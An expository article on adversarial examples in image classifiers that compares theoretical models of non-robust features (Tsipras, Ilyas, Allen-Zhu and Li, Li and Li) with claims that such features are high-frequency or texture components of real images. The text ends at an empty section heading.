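# Non-robust components in theoretical data models and the high-frequency and texture features of real images

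## Adversarial examples, non-robust features and image frequencies

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a trained model gives a wrong answer. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how training data affect models' vulnerability to such inputs, describes a stop sign that a classifier labels as a speed limit sign after a change too small for a person to notice.

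Some of the proposed explanations are theorems about artificial data in which each input contains a strong signal for its class and one or more weak signals for the same class. These theorems usually show that a network picks up the weak signals in ordinary training, which lets an attacker overwrite them with a small change, and discards them in adversarial training. For example, Li and Li (2024) treat an image as a list of patches that hold strong or weak features. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, cite earlier constructions by Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) and by Nakkiran (2019), which add to every input a low-magnitude signal that encodes the true label.

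Theorists build the weak signal into these models. The theorems can explain why real classifiers fail only if something in real photographs plays the same role, and it should be measurable. Authors often suggest fine texture or noise-like detail, which usually means the image's high frequencies. The proofs do not depend on this suggestion, so it needs separate evidence, which requires exact definitions of both the features and the frequencies.

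### Perturbation budgets and adversarial training

A digital image is a list x of d numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel and colour channel. In CIFAR-10, a much-used collection of small photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, so d is 3,072. The attacker adds a second list of numbers, the perturbation δ, and feeds x + δ to the model. Without a limit on δ the attacker could simply swap one picture for another, so researchers fix a perturbation budget ε, the largest size that δ may have. Two measures of size are common:

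- the ℓ2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), which is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images;
- the ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, which is the largest change to any single number.

Ilyas and colleagues use an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. An attacker who spreads it evenly over an image's 3,072 numbers moves each by about 0.009, a little over two of the 255 steps in which image files usually store brightness. The attacker can instead put the whole budget into one number and move it by half its range. A typical ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, which Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) use for adversarial training in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*. Under this budget, the attacker cannot make the single large change but can move all 3,072 numbers by eight steps at once, which gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.7. Results under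 the two budgets are therefore not directly comparable.

Attackers mostly use projected gradient descent to find a damaging δ. They compute how the model's loss (its numerical penalty for wrong answers) changes with each pixel, adjust δ slightly to raise the loss, bring δ back within the budget if needed, and repeat.

Standard training chooses the network's weights θ to make the average loss on clean images small:

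minimise over θ: E[ L(θ; x, y) ]

Here y is the correct label and E is the average over the data. Adversarial training puts the attacker inside the average:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

In practice the maximum is approximate. Ilyas and colleagues run seven steps of projected gradient descent on each image during training. Standard accuracy is accuracy on clean test images, and robust accuracy is accuracy on attacked ones. Robust accuracy always depends on the attack, since a stronger attack may lower it.

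### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a single number. A feature might measure how furry the pictured object is or how bright the top left corner is. They rescale each feature to have mean zero and variance one over the data, and they state the definitions for two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1.

A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if it correlates with the label on clean data:

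E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if a correlation of at least γ survives the worst permitted change to every image:

E[ min over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero and fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. An attacker can therefore make the feature's average correlation with the label negative, so a feature that helps classify clean images leads to errors on attacked ones.

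The simplest case shows what decides the matter. Suppose f is linear, f(x) = w · x + b, with a correlation of ρ. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget does best by moving the image straight along w, which lowers y · f by ε‖w‖₂. The correlation that remains is ρ − ε‖w‖₂. Because the feature has variance one, 1/‖w‖₂ equals s, the standard deviation of the images along the direction w. So the feature is non-robust exactly when

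ε > ρ · s

A linear feature fails when its link to the label is weak, when images vary little along its direction, or through a combination of the two. In a related result, Ilyas and colleagues prove that for data drawn from two Gaussian (bell-shaped) classes with a fixed total variance, the loss an attacker can add is smallest when the data vary equally in every direction.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, pointed out that the definitions allow a useful non-robust feature to be a combination of a useful robust feature and a useless non-robust one. The non-robust part would then not be predictive by itself. Ilyas and colleagues accept this as a gap in their formal framework but reply that a network could not have learned from such combinations in the way their experiments require.

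### Two altered datasets

Those experiments change the training images but not the training method. In the first, Ilyas and colleagues try to remove non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They take an adversarially trained network and treat the activations of its last layer before the output as the features it uses. For each training image x, they pick another training image at random and adjust its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps until the network's activations nearly match those for x. They give the resulting image the label of x. The features that the robust network uses should now fit the label, while everything else comes from the random starting image and should be unrelated to the label. As a control, they repeat the procedure with a standard network. They then train a new network on each set of images and test it on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, both clean and under ℓ2 attack.

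| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 0.25 | Accuracy at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robustified | Standard | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Control, from a standard network | Standard | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

With standard training on the robustified images, a network withstands nearly half of the attacks at the smaller budget, compared with almost none after standard training on the originals. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on the training data. Adversarial training on the original images still produces a network that withstands far more attacks. Part of the gap comes from training on robustified images and testing on ordinary ones, since at ε = 0.25 a network trained on robustified images scores 62.49% on unseen robustified test images and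 48.27% on the ordinary test set.

The second construction instead tries to make only the non-robust features agree with the labels. Ilyas and colleagues take a standard network, choose a target class t for each training image, and perturb the image by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 norm until the network classifies it as t. They then label the image t. To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels, such as a dog labeled as a ship. They train a new network on this set and test it on the original test images with their correct labels.

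When the targets were random, the fresh network reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. It reached 87.9% on Restricted ImageNet, which has larger photographs in nine broad animal classes. A harder version of the experiment shifts every class to the next one in a fixed order, so all images of one class receive the same wrong label. The visible content of a picture then predicts the wrong answer, and a network that relied on it would do worse than chance on the real test set. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet. When a robust network made the perturbations instead of the standard one, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 5.8%, and the fresh network mostly learned the shifted labels.

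The small perturbations that fool a standard network can contain real information about the target class, enough to classify unaltered photographs, but not all of them do. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial perturbations from which a new network learns nothing useful. They also cite Goh, who found that robust features leaking into the new labels can account for a small part of the accuracy with random targets.

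*Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeats the experiment on five medical image collections, extending the result beyond everyday photographs. The perturbed images were relabelled at random, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 for the perturbations. A network trained only on the relabelled images scored 59.24% on tissue slides, against 11% for guessing, and 81.62% on a pneumonia task, against 50%. These figures are averages over the classes, so a common class cannot inflate them. The images were small, at 32 × 32 pixels, and all the networks were convolutional, meaning they scan the image with small learned filters.

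Neither construction shows what the features look like, and the definitions contain no condition on detail, scale or texture. The link to fine detail is an interpretation. Mouton and colleagues describe non-robust features as noise-like patterns when isolated in an image. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, suggests that people may miss them because they cannot grasp "high-frequency features" spread across the picture. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) think the nearly invisible high-frequency features in their filtering experiments are likely related to the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues.

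### Image frequency and filters

Image frequency is the rate at which brightness varies across a picture. The two-dimensional Fourier transform measures it by rewriting the picture as a sum of striped wave patterns. Each pattern has a direction and a number of cycles across the image, and the transform gives its strength (amplitude) and its position (phase). For a greyscale image of n × n pixels, with x(a, b) the brightness at column a and row b, the coefficient of the wave with u cycles across and v cycles down is

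z(u, v) = Σₐ Σ_b x(a, b) · exp(−2πi(ua + vb)/n)

The inverse transform adds the waves up and returns the original image exactly. An image of constant brightness contains only the zero frequency, while a sharp edge contains many high frequencies. The same procedure applies separately to each of the three channels of a colour image.

The transform preserves ℓ2 length up to a constant factor. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget can therefore use it at any frequency, and a low-frequency perturbation uses as much of the budget as an equally strong high-frequency one.

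Plots of the coefficients usually have the zero frequency at the centre, so frequency increases with distance from the centre. A low-pass filter keeps the coefficients near the centre, sets the rest to zero and transforms back, which leaves a blurred picture. A high-pass filter removes the coefficients near the centre and keeps the rest, which leaves faint outlines and fine grain. Wang and colleagues set the cutoff with a circle of radius r. Coefficients at a distance of at most r from the centre make up the low-frequency component, all others make up the high-frequency component, and the two components add up to the original image. Yin and colleagues use squares of a stated width instead.

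The cutoff matters a great deal when comparing experiments. On a 32 × 32 image, a circle of radius 4 encloses about 5% of the coefficients and one of radius 12 about 43%. The "high-frequency component" at r = 4 therefore contains about 95% of the coefficients, including many that shape the visible outline of an object.

These waves differ greatly in strength. The power spectrum is the squared amplitude at each frequency k, averaged over all directions. In natural images it falls roughly as 1/k², so doubling the frequency cuts the power to about a quarter. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) reports a slope close to −2 on logarithmic axes, over more than a tenfold range of frequency, in random patches from a standard collection of photographs. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) dates the first report of this pattern to 1987 and mentions one explanation,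 that photographs are collages of independent objects whose sizes follow a power law. The 1/k² rule describes collections of images better than single images. *Pattern theory* notes that the exponent varies from image to image and clusters around 2. *1/f2 Characteristics and Isotropy in the Fourier Power Spectra of Visual Art* found that the slopes for photographs of faces and household objects differ significantly from those for cartoons and comics, which follow the rule.

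This spectrum makes it somewhat plausible at first that non-robust features are high-frequency ones. If power falls as 1/k², the standard deviation s of a single wave's strength falls roughly as 1/k. By the condition ε > ρ · s, an attacker then needs only a tenth of the budget to reverse a linear feature at ten times the frequency, if its correlation with the label is the same. But the power spectrum does not measure that correlation, and a strong low-frequency wave can also satisfy the condition if its correlation with the label is weak enough. The argument also assumes linear features, whereas the features networks compute are far from linear.

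The spectrum also affects what "high-frequency" means for a perturbation. Random pixel noise has equal power at all frequencies on average, so a much larger share of its power is at high frequencies than in a photograph. Yin and colleagues use "high" and "low" relative to natural images.

### Function frequency

"Frequency" can also mean function frequency, or response frequency, which is the rate at which a network's output varies as its whole input changes. *Frequency Principle* (2019) compares this with image frequency for handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels. Image frequency describes how brightness varies with the two coordinates of the image, while response frequency describes how the classifier's output varies with all 784 pixel values.

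Image frequency and function frequency can each be high while the other is low. A classifier that measures only a picture's average brightness uses the lowest image frequency, yet its output may flip back and forth as the picture gets slightly brighter, so its function frequency is high. Another classifier may respond gradually to the strength of a one-pixel checkerboard, which is a low function frequency even though the checkerboard has the highest image frequency. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) notes that a mapping with strong high response frequencies can change its output greatly after a small change of input. This nearly describes adversarial vulnerability, but it doesn't specify which image frequencies the small change contains.

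Direct measurement of function frequency is impractical, because it would require a Fourier transform over thousands of input dimensions. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, use two substitutes. One is to blend from one test image to another in 50 to 100 small steps and measure how fast the network's output fluctuates on the way. On CIFAR-10, as training went on, the output became smoother between images of the same class and less smooth between images of different classes. The other is to disturb the training labels with a wave of chosen frequency and watch when the network begins to fit it. In one version the disturbance follows

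S(x) = α(1 + sin(2πf⟨x, V⟩))

where α sets its size and ⟨x, V⟩ measures how much of a fixed pattern V the image x contains. If V is a striped wave, the spacing of its stripes is an image frequency, while f is a function frequency, and the experimenter can set each without touching the other. In this experiment networks most readily learned functions of the low image frequencies that are common in photographs.

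Confusion between image frequency and response frequency has persisted. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* repeats the claim that networks learn low frequencies before high ones, and applies it to both kinds of frequency. *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (2024) calls such misconceptions widespread. It accepts the claim only for response frequency, because the image frequencies that a network learns first depend on the dataset.

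Texture is also distinct from high image frequency. It is a local, repeated surface pattern and can consist of broad, low-frequency stripes. An object's sharp outline is part of its shape but still needs high frequencies. In the images measured in *Visual adaptation and the amplitude spectra of radiological images*, fatty and dense tissue have similar amplitudes at each frequency and differ in texture mainly through the phases of their frequency components.

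## What the theoretical data models call a non-robust component

The condition ε > ρ · s means that an attacker can reverse a linear feature if its link to the label is weak or if images vary little along it. The condition does not explain why a network would learn such a feature. To prove anything about learning, theorists must also fully specify the data, the network and the training procedure. In three of four such models, the weakness is in the data from the start, while in the fourth it develops in the network's weights during training.

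### One reliable coordinate and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, use two equally likely classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input is a list of d + 1 numbers:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x_{d+1} ~ N(ηy, 1), independently

Here N(m, v) is a Gaussian distribution with mean m and variance v. With p = 0.95, the coordinate x₁ indicates the correct class 95% of the time. Each of the other coordinates is almost useless alone, because the label shifts its mean by only η while its noise has standard deviation 1. For d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, each of them has the correct sign about 51% of the time.

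Averaging all the weak coordinates keeps the signal at 0.03 but shrinks the noise to 1/√d = 0.01, so the sign of the average is correct in more than 99% of cases. To get the highest accuracy, a classifier should therefore rely on the weak coordinates and largely ignore x₁.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 2η can shift every weak coordinate by 0.06, which moves its mean from ηy to −ηy. The weak coordinates then have the same distribution as those of the opposite class, and the averaging classifier is right less than 1% of the time. The attacker cannot change the sign of x₁ with any budget below 1.

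The condition from the previous section gives the same threshold for a single weak coordinate and for the average of the weak coordinates. A single coordinate is only weakly correlated with the label, at about 0.03, and has a standard deviation of about 1. The average is strongly correlated with the label, at about 0.95, but varies little, with a standard deviation of about 0.032. The product of correlation and standard deviation is about 0.03 in both cases.

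Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with standard error of at most e has robust accuracy of at most e · p/(1 − p) against perturbations of size up to ε, where ε ≥ 2η. When p = 0.95, p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

The proof compares two cases that look identical to the classifier. In the first, which has probability 1 − p, a clean input has the label −1 but its x₁ is wrong and equals +1. In the second, which has probability p, an input has the label +1 and a correct x₁, but the attacker has shifted its weak coordinates to imitate the class −1. A classifier that outputs −1 is right on the clean input and wrong on the attacked one. To exceed an accuracy of p, it must classify some of the rare clean cases correctly, and it then misclassifies the matching attacked cases, which are 19 times as common when p = 0.95.

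A further theorem compares standard and adversarial training of a linear classifier (a support vector machine). Standard training gives over 99% standard accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives accuracy p on both clean and attacked inputs, because it sets the weights on all the weak coordinates to zero. Each unit of weight on a weak coordinate adds η to the average margin but lets the attacker subtract ε, which is at least 2η.

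Whether a component is robust here depends on the attacker's norm. To cancel the weak signal, an attacker must subtract η from all d coordinates, a perturbation of ℓ2 length η√d = 3. Flipping the sign of x₁ requires a perturbation of ℓ2 length just over 1. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 2 could therefore flip the "robust" coordinate but could not cancel the signal in the "non-robust" ones.

### A mismatch between the data and the attacker's norm

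Ilyas and colleagues use the ℓ2 norm and replace separate coordinates with directions. Their inputs follow

x ~ N(y · μ, Σ)

where μ is the centre of the class +1 and the covariance matrix Σ records how much the data vary in each direction. Standard training estimates μ and Σ by maximum likelihood and then predicts the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. The factor Σ⁻¹ gives a direction more weight the less the data vary along it. In effect, the classifier measures distance in units of the data's own spread, while the attacker's budget measures it in plain ℓ2 length.

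In a two-dimensional example of this effect, μ = (1, 0.2) and the variance is 1 along the horizontal axis and 0.01 along the vertical axis. A classifier that uses only the horizontal coordinate is correct on 84.1% of inputs. One that uses only the vertical coordinate is correct on 97.7%, because the data hardly vary in that direction, although the class centres are much closer together along it. Standard training learns the weights (1, 20) and reaches 98.7% accuracy. An attacker can move a class centre across the resulting boundary with a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.25, even though each centre is 1.02 away from the midpoint between the classes.

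Ilyas and colleagues express the damage exactly for an attacker who pays a penalty for the size of the perturbation instead of facing a fixed limit. If C sets the penalty and v₁, …, v_d are the variances in the d principal directions, the attack raises the loss by

Σᵢ [ (C·vᵢ / (C·vᵢ − 1))² − 1 ]

A direction with C·v = 11 adds 0.21 to the loss, and one with C·v = 2 adds 3. Low-variance directions therefore account for most of the vulnerability.

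Adversarial training leaves the estimate of μ unchanged and replaces Σ with a larger matrix:

Σ_r = ½Σ + (1/λ)·I + √( (1/λ)·Σ + ¼Σ² )

I is the identity matrix, which has the same variance in every direction, and 1/λ shrinks to zero as the budget does. In a slightly relaxed version of the problem, the formula holds for budgets up to some limit. In the two-dimensional example, setting 1/λ to 0.1 raises the variance the classifier assumes from 1 to 1.19 along the horizontal axis and from 0.01 to 0.14 along the vertical axis. The weights become (0.84, 1.46). An attacker now needs a perturbation of length 0.67 instead of 0.25, and standard accuracy falls from 98.7% to 90.8%.

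The non-robust component in this model is a direction in which a small perturbation by the attacker is large relative to the data. Such a component can be a strong predictor, and in the example it is the better predictor of the two. Distributions of this kind do not always force a choice between accuracy and robustness. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar one in which adversarial training finds a perfectly accurate and robust classifier, while standard training finds one that is accurate but not robust.

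### Dense mixtures in the network's weights

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, use data in which nobody has planted a weak signal next to a strong one. Their model is sparse coding, a common description of images as sums of a few building blocks from a large dictionary:

x = Mz + ξ

The building blocks are the columns M₁, …, M_d of the matrix M, which have length one and are at right angles to one another. The entries of the hidden vector z are the amounts of each block in the image, and ξ is noise. Only about k of the d entries of z are nonzero, with k smaller than √d, and each of these has a size between 1/√k and 1. The label is the sign of w*₁z₁ + … + w*_d z_d, where the fixed numbers w*ⱼ are all of similar size, so every block matters about equally for the label.

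One accurate and robust classifier for these data measures how much of each block is present, ignores amounts below about half of 1/√k, and adds up the rest. To fool it, an attacker has to push individual blocks past the threshold, which takes an ℓ2 budget of order 1/√k. A linear classifier has no threshold, so an attacker can add a tiny amount of every block and the effects accumulate, which takes a budget of only order 1/√d. Allen-Zhu and Li state their main theorems for k = d^0.36, which is about 28 when d = 10,000. Ignoring constants, the two budgets are then 0.19 and 0.01.

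Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. A ReLU outputs max(0, z), and with a bias subtracted from its input it ignores small values, so the network can represent the robust classifier. Standard training does not find it. A typical neuron that has picked out block j ends up with the weights

w ≈ Θ(1)·Mⱼ + Σ_{j′≠j} Θ(k/d)·w*ⱼ′·Mⱼ′

where Θ(·) means "of the order of". The term with Mⱼ is the block itself. The sum is the dense mixture, a small amount of every other block.

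The mixture has almost no effect on clean images. An image contains only about k blocks, so the mixture's response to it is at most about k/d times the image's length, up to logarithmic factors. A perturbation in the direction of the mixture contains all the blocks, and the response is about k/√d times the perturbation's length. For d = 10,000, the mixture is about 100 times as sensitive to such a perturbation as to a clean image of the same length.

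The mixture forms because each step of gradient descent moves a neuron's weights in directions that agree with the label on average over the data. The sum of all blocks, Mw* = w*₁M₁ + … + w*_d M_d, is always such a direction, because the label is by definition the sign of w*₁z₁ + … + w*_d z_d. Each step adds a little of this sum to the weights, and removing it would not lower the loss on clean images. The build-up occurs even with infinite data or a penalty on large weights, and even in neurons that start as pure blocks.

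Allen-Zhu and Li prove that standard training reaches nearly perfect standard accuracy and nearly zero robust accuracy against ℓ2 perturbations somewhat smaller than 1/√k. The damaging perturbation is −y · Mw*, scaled to the maximum allowed size. It does not depend on the network's random starting weights, so it also fools independently trained networks. Further training on adversarial examples removes the mixtures and makes the network robust to any perturbation of nearly this size, while the weights as a whole change by a vanishing fraction. They call this feature purification. A separate result shows that no polynomial of a fixed degree can do much better than guessing under attack on such data, even without noise, which is why thresholds matter.

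Zhou and Pei (2025) use the same formula for the weights in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*. They argue that adversarial training may fail to learn some useful features, because a newly learned feature brings an unpurified mixture with it and can raise the error under attack. They describe k as the number of image classes, but in the original model it is the number of blocks in an image.

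Dense mixtures are a property of the weights, and Allen-Zhu and Li write that the corresponding perturbation directions "do not exist in the original data". Their model therefore needs no synthetic non-robust component. It still contains a non-robust feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, whose definition covers any function of the input. The projection of x onto Mw* correlates with the label, and a small perturbation reverses this correlation. But this feature consists of the same blocks as the robust ones, so an image has no separate component that could be deleted to remove it.

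How robust a model standard training produces depends on the structure of the data. Allen-Zhu and Li note that for suitably balanced Gaussian classes, standard training already gives the best possible robust accuracy.

### The patch model

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, put the non-robust component back into the data. An image is a list of P patches, each with d numbers. Every class y has a robust feature u_y and a non-robust feature v_y. A patch has one of two forms:

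x_p = α_p · u_y + ξ_p (robust patch)

x_p = β_p · v_y + ξ_p (non-robust patch)

The strengths α_p and β_p are positive random numbers, and ξ_p is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. All the features have length one, are at right angles to one another and lie along coordinate axes, so each consists of a single non-zero number in the patch. Two assumptions separate the two kinds of patch:

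- Robust features are stronger: α_p ≫ β_p′ for every robust patch p and non-robust patch p′.
- Non-robust features are denser: Σ α_p^τ ≪ Σ β_p^τ, with each sum running over the patches of its kind. The exponent τ is at least 3 in the proofs.

Together they require a large number of non-robust patches. If an image has one robust patch that is r times as strong as the others, the density assumption with τ = 3 requires more than r³ non-robust patches, which is more than 8 for r = 2 and more than 1,000 for r = 10. But the appendix treats P as a constant, so "much stronger" there can only mean stronger by a fixed factor.

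Li and Li set β to about σ√d, the total length of the noise in a patch, and describe the non-robust patches as noise-like. They resemble noise only in length, because the noise is spread over d coordinates while the feature occupies one, where it is √d times as large as the typical noise value. In a patch of 100 numbers, the non-robust feature is ten times the standard deviation of the noise.

The learner is a two-layer convolutional network. It computes a score for each class i and predicts the class with the highest score:

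F_i(X) = Σ_r Σ_p g(⟨w_{i,r}, x_p⟩)

The network applies each filter w_{i,r} to every patch and adds up the responses. The function g is a smoothed ReLU that is zero for negative inputs, equals z^q/(qϱ^{q−1}) for inputs between 0 and a threshold ϱ, and is linear above ϱ. The main analysis takes q = 3, so g is cubic between 0 and ϱ.

Li and Li show that filters containing only the non-robust features fit the clean data almost perfectly but fail under attack, while filters containing only the robust features fit the data equally well and withstand the attack. Accuracy and robustness are therefore compatible in this model, unlike in that of Tsipras and colleagues, and whether the trained network is robust depends on which solution training reaches.

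Their Theorem 4.3 covers standard training. With high probability, for large enough d, the trained network classifies all the training images correctly and nearly all the clean test images. It also classifies correctly when it receives only the non-robust features. The following perturbation then fools it on almost every image:

δ_p = −β_p · v_y + ε · v_y′ in non-robust patches, and δ_p = 0 in robust patches

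The attack replaces the true class's non-robust feature with that of a randomly chosen wrong class y′. As in the sparse coding model, the attacker does not need to know the network.

Theorem 4.4 shows that, after adversarial training, the network classifies every training image correctly under every ℓ∞ perturbation up to ε, learns the robust features, and has almost no error on attacked test images. Li and Li use a single gradient step as the training attack because they cannot compute the worst perturbation exactly. They leave the proof for multi-step projected gradient descent to future work.

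### How the features compete during training

The proofs follow two numbers. Each filter for class i is approximately A·u_i + B·v_i, so A measures how much of the robust feature it has learned and B how much of the non-robust one. Both start out small, where g is cubic, and each training step then increases them roughly in proportion to

A² · Σ α_p³ and B² · Σ β_p³

Growth depends on the square of the current value, so a small lead quickly becomes a large one. Under the density assumption, B has that lead. Once B is large, the network classifies the training images correctly, the loss becomes nearly flat, and A stops growing before it reaches a useful size.

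In adversarial training, the attack shrinks α_p and β_p in these sums, and learning has two phases. In the first, the network hardly responds to its input, so its gradients are small, the one-step attack is weak, and the network learns the non-robust feature much as in standard training. The second begins when B is large enough for the attack to reach its full size ε. Since ε is larger than β, the attack then removes the non-robust feature entirely, and B stops growing. The attack cannot remove more than ε from α, so A continues to grow and eventually overtakes B.

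Li and Li also ran a simulation with two classes. Each image has one robust patch with α = 2 and 15 non-robust patches with β = 1. The exponent is 3 and the budget is ε = 1.2.

| | Robust feature | Non-robust feature |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patches | 1 | 15 |
| Strength in each patch | 2 | 1 |
| Early growth factor | 1 × 2³ = 8 | 15 × 1³ = 15 |
| Strength left after an attack of 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
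| Growth factor under the full attack | 0.8³ ≈ 0.51 | 0 |

Suppose that A and B start from the same small value a. With t for training time in suitable units, the growth rule gives 1/A = 1/a − 8t and 1/B = 1/a − 15t. B grows without bound as t approaches 1/(15a), when A has only slightly more than doubled, to 15a/7. For the robust feature to grow without bound at the same time, its starting value would have to be almost twice as large.

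Under the full attack, the non-robust feature stops growing. The robust feature still grows, but at about a sixteenth of its earlier rate for the same A. In the simulation, this change came after about 150 of 1,000 training rounds. Until then, the network had perfect standard accuracy but zero robust accuracy, which then began to rise.

This result depends on the exponent and on α. With an exponent of 4, the early growth factors would be 16 and 15, so the robust feature would be slightly ahead. Raising α from 2 to 2.5 with the exponent at 3 would have the same effect, since 2.5³ is about 15.6. In this model, standard training therefore favours non-robust features only for certain combinations of strength and number, and having many weak features is not enough.

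The calculation also ignores features that an attacker can add. With the same budget, an attacker could add a false robust feature of strength 1.2 to each of the 15 non-robust patches. A network that relied only on robust features, and had learned both classes equally well, would then receive a true signal of 0.8 from one patch and a false signal of 1.2 from each of the other fifteen, so it would choose the wrong class. The proof rules this out by treating the number of patches as a constant and α as far larger than ε, but these assumptions don't fit a simulation with 16 patches and α = 2. Li and Li measured robust accuracy with projected gradient descent, which may miss this perturbation because the smoothed ReLU is flat at zero and gives almost no gradient towards a feature that the image lacks.

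The choice of norm matters here, as it did for Tsipras and colleagues. Li and Li write that their results extend easily from ℓ∞ to other norms, including ℓ2. That is plausible if every patch has its own perturbation budget. With a single ℓ2 budget for the whole image, erasing the 15 non-robust features takes a perturbation of length √15 ≈ 3.9, while erasing the robust one takes a perturbation of length 2.

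### No model specifies an image frequency

None of the four models contains a variable for image frequency, and their theorems do not depend on where pixels are. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same fixed way (within each patch, for the patch model) leaves the theorems and the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms of all perturbations unchanged. But the shuffle changes the image frequencies, turning a smooth gradient into something like noise.

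The non-robust component can even have the lowest possible frequency. If the weak coordinates of Tsipras and colleagues are the pixels of a picture, the class +1 is slightly brighter than the class −1, and the attack darkens or brightens the whole picture evenly. Reversing the sign of every other pixel, in a checkerboard pattern, leaves the mathematics unchanged and moves the component to the highest frequency. The dense mixture of Allen-Zhu and Li can also have either frequency. If the building blocks are single pixels, Mw* is a uniform grey image when all the w*ⱼ are equal, and a checkerboard when their signs alternate.

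In the Gaussian model, rotating the axes leaves the ℓ2 results unchanged, so the low-variance directions may be pixels, waves or anything else. Photographs vary least at high frequencies, which links this model to frequency more closely than the other models. That link comes from measurements of photographs, since the model allows any covariance matrix Σ.

The sparse coding theorem for ℓ2 attacks also allows any set of orthogonal basis vectors, including waves. The ℓ∞ version requires the absolute values in each row and column of M to have a small sum, which excludes waves that extend across the whole image. Allen-Zhu and Li mention frequency-based explanations only as related work, and add that mixtures learned from natural images may have structure beyond being dense.

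The patch model comes closest to specifying a picture, because its features lie along coordinate axes. Read literally, each feature is one bright pixel in an otherwise empty patch. In the formula for the Fourier transform, a single pixel of brightness 1 at position (a, b) gives

|z(u, v)| = |exp(−2πi(ua + vb)/n)| = 1 for every u and v

The pixel has a flat spectrum, with every frequency at equal strength. This is true of both the robust and the non-robust features. If the patches formed a regular grid, the repeated non-robust pixel would form evenly spaced dots, a pattern one could call a texture. Almost all of the pattern's power would fall on evenly spaced frequencies from zero to the highest, without being concentrated at the high ones.

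The single-pixel form also matters for the proof. An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 1.2 can change the strength of a one-pixel feature by at most 1.2. If the feature were a checkerboard of the same ℓ2 length, spread over all 100 numbers of a patch, the attacker could change its strength by 12 through small changes to every pixel, more than enough to reverse a robust feature with α = 2. Replacing single-pixel features with waves would therefore require new assumptions about the strengths.

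Li and Li mention texture only to illustrate the model, comparing non-robust patches to the textures of cats and elephants blended into a random background. Their definitions do not give the two kinds of feature different spectra. A low-pass filter applied to a single patch would leave the same share of power in a robust feature as in a non-robust one.

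## The argument from the data models to real images

The theorems still hold if the pixels of every image are shuffled in the same way, so they don't show whether the weak signals in photographs are fine or coarse. Papers that connect the theorems to texture or fine detail do so in the surrounding text, by comparison with familiar pictures.

### How authors describe the match

Li and Li argue that their patch data align with realistic images. A convolutional network with small filters processes a photograph in small pieces. A few pieces show something a person recognises at once, such as a cat's ears or an elephant's nose, and these correspond to the robust patches. Most of the others, such as the blended animal textures mentioned earlier, look like random noise to a person. Li and Li cite earlier studies, including those of Tsipras and colleagues and of Ilyas and colleagues, for the split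 into strong, sparse features and weak, dense ones. Neither of those two studies counted how many patches of a photograph carry each kind of feature.

Texture fits the model only in part. In the model, every non-robust patch of class y contains the same vector v_y with a positive strength β. In striped fur, the position of the stripes varies between patches. Where the stripes are shifted by half a period, a filter receives the negative of its pattern, and the smoothed ReLU outputs zero. If the stripes sit at a random position in each patch, the growth factor of the non-robust feature is multiplied by about 0.21, the average of max(0, cos φ)³ over all positions φ. In Li and Li's simulation, that would reduce the factor from 15 to about 3.2, well below the robust feature's 8, and standard training would favour the robust feature. Practical convolutional networks slide their filters in small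 steps, so the filters cover the stripes at many positions, which would restore some of the non-robust feature's advantage.

Mouton and colleagues reason that people generally cannot recognise non-robust features, because small perturbations reverse them, and that these features therefore look like noise when isolated. That does not always follow, since the weak signal in the model of Tsipras and colleagues can be an even brightening of the whole picture.

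*Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (2026) gives a more cautious version of the argument. It predicts that a network will be sensitive along high-frequency directions if those directions help predict the label. It treats reliance on texture separately, as something that can arise when local texture predicts the training labels better than shape does.

### Elimadi's toy experiment

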